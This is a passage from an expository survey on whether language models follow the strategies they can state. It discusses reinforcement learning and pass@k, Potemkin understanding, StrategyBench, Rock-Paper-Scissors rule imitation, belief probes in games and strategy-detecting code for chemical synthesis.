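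The boundary applies to learners that can rely only on such swaps. Chang and colleagues filled their tables at random so that there was no general rule to learn. Arithmetic does have general rules, and a model that learned them could answer correctly outside the coverage, which would show that it was doing more than this kind of pattern matching. The test is difficult to run on a real language model because it requires fixed-length inputs and a known training set.

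Under this definition, pattern matching is also less superficial than it sounds. Within the coverage, the networks grouped equivalent fragments in their internal activity, and interventions showed that these groups affected the answers. The networks had formed a useful abstraction, but it was limited to the combinations that the training data supported.

### Does reinforcement learning add strategies?

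Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new methods. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues argued that it does not. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

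$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and a harder one 2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 16 to 45 per cent. But with 200 attempts at each problem, the base model's average chance of solving a problem at least once is about 99 per cent, while the trained model's is only 50 per cent.

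Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given few attempts at a problem, but the base models did better when given many. The pattern appeared across several model families, training algorithms and benchmarks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The base models could also already produce the solutions that the trained models gave. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes good solutions more likely but does not extend what a model can solve. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could add new ways of reasoning.

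A weakness of this argument is that a model with enough attempts can reach the right final number by luck or faulty reasoning, so one success in several hundred attempts is poor evidence of a strategy unless someone checks the working. It is also debatable whether a model "has" a method it almost never uses. Reinforcement learning that raises a method's use from 1 per cent to 90 per cent has changed which strategy the model usually uses, even if the method was there before.

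Yuan, Chen and colleagues defend the other view in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They claim that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine basic skills it already has. For example, a model that can reverse a word and double each of its letters might learn to do one after the other.

Later results have been mixed. *Select and Improve* (2026) studied chains of calculations in a finite number system. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. When the fine-tuning examples included two-part chains, the models learned to solve longer ones. When the examples included no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the models had learned the individual skills. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

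*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on tasks that combine skills also improves the individual skills, but training on the individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes changing the order of the training problems, which, according to its title, can take a model beyond its base abilities.

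The results may conflict because the models differed in what they could do before reinforcement learning. If a model never combines two skills correctly, reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen. If it succeeds even occasionally, training can make those successes common and then extend them to longer problems. This would explain why a few two-part examples helped so much in *Select and Improve*, and it would also be consistent with the result that Yuan and colleagues report. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring how often each model combines the skills correctly before reinforcement learning and checking whether that rate predicts which models improve.

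## Stating a strategy and following it

Asking a model which method it uses is quicker than altering problems to find out. Models answer such questions fluently, and they can also write out a strategy on request before seeing the problem. These statements are useful evidence only if they match the strategy the model uses, so researchers have begun to compare the two.

### Defining a concept and using it

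GPT-4o can correctly explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that don't rhyme, and when asked about the result, it correctly answered that they don't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) collects many such cases. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

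Their argument is about exams. A teacher can test whether someone understands haikus with a few questions, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define a haiku wrongly and also write every haiku wrongly in the same way. To make this exact, Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks each relevant text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which

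$$f\in F_h \ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \;\Longrightarrow\; f=f^*.$$

A person who passes the keystone must have understood the concept. A model might hold an interpretation outside $F_h$ and could then pass but still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. It covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and equally often when asked to edit one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were given.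 The paper reports this last figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to produce a correct example 23 per cent of the time, and Qwen2-VL 62 per cent.

In a further test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged it without being told where it came from. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases and o3-mini in fewer than 2 per cent. Consistency did not guarantee correctness, since DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself almost as rarely as o3-mini but failed more than half of the editing tasks.

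One objection is that a definition is a poor keystone even for people, since students can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues accepted this and tried stricter keystones, which also required correct answers to several classification questions. Models that passed these did only modestly better afterwards. But the later test was strict, because a model had to answer ten more questions correctly, and one that gets each question right 90 per cent of the time would do so only about 35 per cent of the time.

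Another objection is that people might fail the same tasks. In response, the paper gives examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. Those examples are convincing, but no group of people took the test, so there is no human failure rate for comparison. Many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one in the right metre. Rhyme and metre also depend on sound, while a model works with tokens, so some failures may occur because the model knows a rule but lacks the skill to apply it. For the psychological biases, the correct answers were experts' judgements of Reddit posts, and reasonable people could disagree with them. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

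These objections weaken the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways no person would, but they do much less to weaken the narrower finding that a model can define a concept correctly and then fail to use it.

### Writing a strategy for a new task

Definitions of rhyme schemes are common in textbooks, so a model can repeat one. But to write a strategy for an unfamiliar task, it has to work out what the examples have in common. *StrategyLLM* (2024) used language models to generate, carry out, improve and evaluate strategies. *StrategyBench* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that measures how well models generate strategies and carry them out.

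In their set-up, one model, the generator, reads three solved examples of a task and writes a general strategy. A second model, the executor, receives the strategy and a new question but not the examples, and must reply with only the final answer. The generator was usually Qwen3-8B and the executor the smaller Qwen3-4B.

The tasks come from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Tan and colleagues cut its 108 candidate tasks to 44. A larger Qwen model gave each subtask up to two points on each of five questions, including whether the answers are objective, whether a few examples reveal the rule, and whether a strategy is likely to help. A subtask needed full marks on whether a strategy is likely to help to stay in the benchmark. People then checked the selection. The benchmark can't show how often written strategies help in general, because it leaves out tasks where they seemed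 unlikely to help.

Correctness is the share of right answers over three attempts at the same question. Stability is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, whether or not it is right. If the right answer is 12 and the executor replies 15, 15 and 12, its correctness is one third and its stability is two thirds. The lowest possible stability is one third, when all three answers differ. For a second measure of stability, the order of the solved examples changes between attempts.

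The benchmark also scores the quality of the strategy text, but only for conciseness and format. For a strategy of $m$ sentences $u_1,\dots,u_m$, conciseness is

$$1-\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sim}(u_i,u_j),$$

or one minus the average similarity between pairs of sentences. A strategy of one sentence automatically scores 1, so "Always answer yes" would be perfectly concise. Neither measure checks whether the strategy is right.

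| Per cent correct | Examples only | Strategy only | Step by step | Step by step with strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 34.3 | 15.9 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Logic | 11.2 | 38.6 | 43.1 | 55.3 |
| Language | 4.4 | 22.1 | 19.4 | 36.1 |
| Spatial | 0.7 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| Procedural | 0.8 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 26.0 |
| Induction | 0.6 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 40.9 |

On numerical tasks, the strategy alone did worse than the examples alone. This makes sense if the executor has to answer immediately, because the right method for a long calculation is little help to a model that cannot write out its steps. When the executor could reason step by step, adding a strategy raised its score in every category, by 4 to 17 points.

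This is good evidence that the strategies contain something useful, but it is less clear what. With examples only, the executor scored below 1 per cent in three categories. The benchmark includes yes-or-no and multiple-choice tasks, where guessing would score far higher, so it may have lost marks for the form of its answers. A strategy containing an instruction to reply with a single letter would then raise the score without conveying any method.

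The scores for a strategy's text did not predict how useful the strategy was. When the generator saw 30 examples instead of one, correctness rose from 17.3 to 25.5 per cent, but the share of strategies in the required format fell from 31 to 15 per cent. On tasks like those in its training data, fine-tuning the generator on good strategies raised that share from 7 to 62 per cent and made answers more stable, but correctness fell slightly.

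How useful a strategy was also depended on the executor. With strategies from the same 8-billion-parameter generator, the 4-billion-parameter executor answered 20.9 per cent of questions correctly, and the 8-billion-parameter executor answered 17.7 per cent. Tan and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a bad strategy from a good one that the executor failed to follow. A researcher could separate the two by giving the executor a correct strategy written by a person, and then a deliberately wrong one. If the executor is following the text, it should give the particular wrong answers that the wrong strategy implies.

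### Matching the moves and missing the rule

Checking whether a model follows a strategy is easier when the researcher has written the rule. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player always plays the move that would have beaten the opponent's previous move, so it plays Paper after Rock, Scissors after Paper, and Rock after Scissors. A second player tries to imitate the first.

| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
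|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's previous move | Rock | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Paper | Scissors |
| Player who follows the rule | Paper | Paper | Scissors | Rock | Scissors | Rock |
| Imitator | Rock | Scissors | Paper | Scissors | Rock | Paper |

Both players choose each move twice, so the imitator matches the first player's frequencies perfectly, but it breaks the rule in every round. It would look like a perfect copy to anyone who compared only the totals. However, an opponent who knew the rule could use it to beat the first player every time, but would gain nothing by using it against the imitator.

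Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, used Rock, Paper, Scissors to measure three abilities separately: matching how often a player makes each move, naming the player's strategy, and carrying out its rule. Sixteen of their players chose moves at random with fixed frequencies, such as 50 per cent Rock and 25 per cent each of Paper and Scissors. The others reacted to earlier moves. The simplest version had three of these reactive players. One played the move that would have beaten the opponent's last move, one played the move that would have lost to it, and one copied it.

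In the naming test, models read 100 to 1,000 rounds and had to identify both players from a list of descriptions. All seven models were less accurate on players that followed a rule than on the others, although the difference was not statistically significant for GPT-5. Longer histories did not improve accuracy and often reduced it. The histories contained enough information to identify the players, because a simple program identified every one correctly by choosing the description that made the observed moves most probable.

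Four models then had to name the players in a 1,000-round game and write the next 1,000 rounds. To compare move frequencies, the researchers used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences,

$$\mathrm{TV}(q,p)=\tfrac12\sum_{c}|q_c-p_c|,$$

where $q_c$ and $p_c$ are the true and generated frequencies of move $c$. A player who should choose Rock, Paper and Scissors 50, 25 and 25 per cent of the time, but chooses them 52, 24 and 24 per cent of the time, is at a distance of 0.02. Among 282 strategies that the models got wrong, 41.8 per cent of the generated sequences were still within 0.02 of the right frequencies.

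This can easily happen when a player copies its opponent. If the opponent plays Rock half the time, so does the copier. A model that mistakes the copier for a random player who favours Rock will get the frequencies right even though it has the wrong rule. The study also found that 62.1 per cent were within 0.10, but this is less informative because some of the random players are that close to each other. For example, frequencies of 50, 25 and 25 per cent differ from 50, 33.3 and 16.7 per cent by only about 0.08.

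A model that writes out 1,000 rounds may make one mistake and then continue from the wrong position. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues also gave the models the true history at each step and asked only for the next move.

| Per cent of next moves correct | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | DeepSeek Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 52.5 | 54.2 | 82.5 | 93.3 |
| Player named correctly | 66.7 | 70.0 | 89.5 | 97.2 |

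Models differ a good deal in how often they make the right move after naming the player correctly. DeepSeek Chat got a third of the moves wrong even when it had named the player correctly and could see the true history, while DeepSeek Reasoner almost always made the right move when it gave the right name. Several models followed the true rule more often than chance even after naming the wrong player.

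Rules that use a longer history were harder to follow. For example, one rule is to play whichever move is missing from the opponent's last two, such as Scissors after Rock and Paper. DeepSeek Reasoner still identified most players who followed these rules, but carried them out less reliably itself. In a separate test with sequences of the letters A, B and C, most models did much worse when each letter depended on the previous eight instead of the previous one to four. Giving them the exact rule and its probabilities did not consistently help.

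That last result suggests trouble keeping track of past moves more than ignorance of the rule. Three letters allow 6,561 histories of length eight, and a model writing a sequence has to find the right one at every step. The models had to produce the moves themselves, whereas a short program could follow any of these rules perfectly. The two GPT-5 models also ran with low reasoning effort. The prompt told models to avoid repeating short patterns, which may have discouraged some from following a rule exactly.

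### Acting on a belief

A player can know the rules of a game, judge the opponent correctly and still make a bad move. In the level-k games, the prompt often described how the opponent thinks. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) instead left the models to infer hidden facts, then compared the information in the models' internal activity, what they stated and what they did. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and they played repeated two-player games, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word.

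The researchers read a language model's internal beliefs with linear probes, which are simple statistical models. They trained each probe to predict a hidden fact, such as how often the opponent chooses action A, from the network's activity just before it chooses its own action. They got the stated beliefs by asking the language model directly. The probes were more accurate than the stated beliefs for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which they had to use a weaker kind of probe.

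They then checked whether the models acted on these beliefs. Suppose a player gets the following points:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 6 | 2 |
| Player chooses B | 3 | 5 |

If the player believes that the opponent chooses A 30 per cent of the time, action A is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2 points on average and action B is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.4, so the player should choose B. A player who chooses A anyway has either ignored the belief or failed to do the calculation.

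The model would have earned more in about 95 per cent of the repeated games if it had always chosen the best action for the belief that the probe found. Llama's play was only 34.4 per cent of the way from random to optimal. In the example above, that means choosing the better action about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

Part of the problem was that Llama preferred the letter A. It often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when that action was labeled A, but a much lower probability when it was labeled B. Llama still preferred A when the researchers changed the order of the options.

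"Belief" may be too strong a word here, since the network does not necessarily use what a probe finds in it. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by pushing the model's internal activity towards a different belief. In the repeated games, this moved the model's choices in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance, so the belief does affect the choices, but weakly. A predictor given only the raw game history also did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's habits. The "belief" behind the 95 per cent figure may therefore be little more than a count of the opponent's past moves.

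The stated beliefs avoid this difficulty because they do not depend on a probe. Here too, the models did worse than they would have done by acting on their stated beliefs about the opponent, which is the study's clearest evidence of a gap between stating and doing. Writing the probe's belief into the prompt changed the models' play considerably but did not consistently earn them more points, so putting a belief into words does not ensure that a model uses it well.

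A model may also choose good actions without working out what type of opponent it faces. In one experiment, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, and the researchers made the type progressively harder to work out. In the hardest version, the probes could barely identify the type, yet the larger models chose the best action more often than in the easier versions. They may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves.

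The models had to reply with a single letter, which left no room to write out the calculation. The results also depend on the model and the game. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and actions nearly disappeared in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

### Strategies written as code in chemistry

Chemists plan a synthesis as a route, a series of reactions that turns materials they can buy into the molecule they want. Software can propose thousands of routes in which each reaction is plausible, but it judges the overall plan poorly. A chemist might prefer to build two halves of a molecule separately and join them late, or to avoid protecting groups, which shield part of a molecule from a reaction but take extra steps to add and remove.

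In *SynthStrategy*, Armstrong, Jončev and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet routes from chemical patents and datasets. They asked it to describe the strategy behind each route and then write a Python function that returns "True" for any route that uses that strategy. The researchers ran each function on the route it came from and had the model repair the ones that failed. After two Gemini models refined the code, the researchers had 1,076 functions.

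This arguably counts as strategic knowledge because the functions describe patterns across whole routes and work on routes the model never saw. One function detects routes that reduce an ester to an alcohol and later oxidise an alcohol. For one drug target, the functions separated three plans that a comparison of the routes' overall shapes had grouped together. They also reproduced known trends in the patents, such as the growth of the Suzuki coupling, a reaction that joins carbon fragments, although the researchers chose the function for each trend by hand.

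Armstrong and colleagues also used the functions as a search tool. They wrote descriptions of 55 complex routes, and the system searched for the route matching each description. The best version of the system ranked the right route in its top three results for 41 of the 55.

Anyone can check code against its description, and the two do not always match. One function in the paper is described as detecting a four-step sequence in which an alcohol becomes an activated intermediate, then an azide, then an amine and finally an amide. The language model that evaluated the functions rated this one "Perfect", but the printed code looks for the four types of reaction without checking their order or whether they happen to the same part of the molecule. It would therefore accept a route that contains all four for unrelated reasons.

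The automatic test could not have caught the mistake because it ran each function only on a route that should return "True". A function that returned "True" for every route would have passed. A better test would include similar routes that lack the strategy.

The search results also depend less on strategy than they first appear to. The system ranked the right route first in 2 of the 55 cases when it compared only the meaning of the request with the descriptions of the functions, and in 33 when it checked only for particular reactions, chemical groups and ring structures. The researchers needed lists compiled by people for those checks because the models produced faulty chemical patterns. The 55 routes were also chosen partly for their rare features, which such checks would find easily.

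The model also saw only finished routes, so it had to recognise a plan that a chemist had already made but never had to choose one for a new molecule. *SynthStrategy* is therefore fair evidence that a model can describe strategies in a form others can test and correct, but it does not show whether the model could plan with them.

### Strategic advice in management

In management, it is harder to tell good advice from advice that only sounds good, because there is no clear check like whether a reaction occurs in a chemical route. A 2026 study found that language models recommend fashionable strategies regardless of the company's situation.

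A business strategy is a choice that depends on the situation, so a model that gives a cement producer and a fashion house the same advice is not using its knowledge of either. It resembles the model that scales up the drying time because the question mentions shirts. A weaker argument, in the models' defence, is that some strategies are fashionable because they suit many companies. A model might also be able to identify when a strategy fails but give the usual advice because it wasn't asked about exceptions. Researchers could test this by giving models pairs of company descriptions that differ only in the one fact that should change the decision.

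Another management study compares how people and models choose analogies. This is a promising test because the business that looks most similar may not be the best analogy. For example, a scooter-hire firm that is useful only once there is a scooter on every corner has more in common with an early telephone company than with a bicycle shop, because both services gain value as their networks grow. A model that picks the telephone company appears to be using this similarity, but the comparison may also have been in its training data, since business books are full of analogies. The test therefore needs new cases. Even if a model chose analogies as well as people do, that wouldn't show that it can make decisions that follow from them.

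### What a correct description is worth

The studies use different measures because they support different claims, and a high score on one says little about the others.

| Claim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The model can describe a strategy | Experts' judgement of whether the description is right |
| The description is useful | Results with the description, without it and with a wrong one |
| The model reproduces overall behaviour | How often it makes each choice |
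| The model follows a conditional rule | Its choices where that rule and other rules give different answers |
| The model acts on what it says | Its actions compared with the best action for its own stated belief |
| Information inside the model affects its choices | Changes in its choices when a researcher alters that information |

An easy measure, such as whether a model matches the frequencies of people's choices, is enough for some purposes. A forecaster may only need to know how many customers will choose each product. But a negotiator who wants to know how a rival will respond to a particular offer needs a model that has the conditional rule.

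A description is weak evidence of use when a model could produce it either way. Suppose that 95 per cent of the models that use a certain strategy can describe it correctly, but so can 80 per cent of those that don't, because the description is in every textbook. If half of all models use the strategy, then the probability that a model with a correct description uses it is

$$\frac{0.95\times0.5}{0.95\times0.5+0.80\times0.5}\approx0.54.$$

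In this example, the description raises the probability that the model uses the strategy from 50 to only 54 per cent. If just 20 per cent of the models that don't use the strategy could describe it, the probability would rise to 83 per cent. A description is therefore more informative when the model learned the policy from examples of risky choices, none of which named the policy. The model had no description of its own behaviour to copy, although it could still have guessed from a general leaning towards risk.

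A wrong description is not strong evidence that a model lacks a method either. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly using a method quite unlike the one it described.
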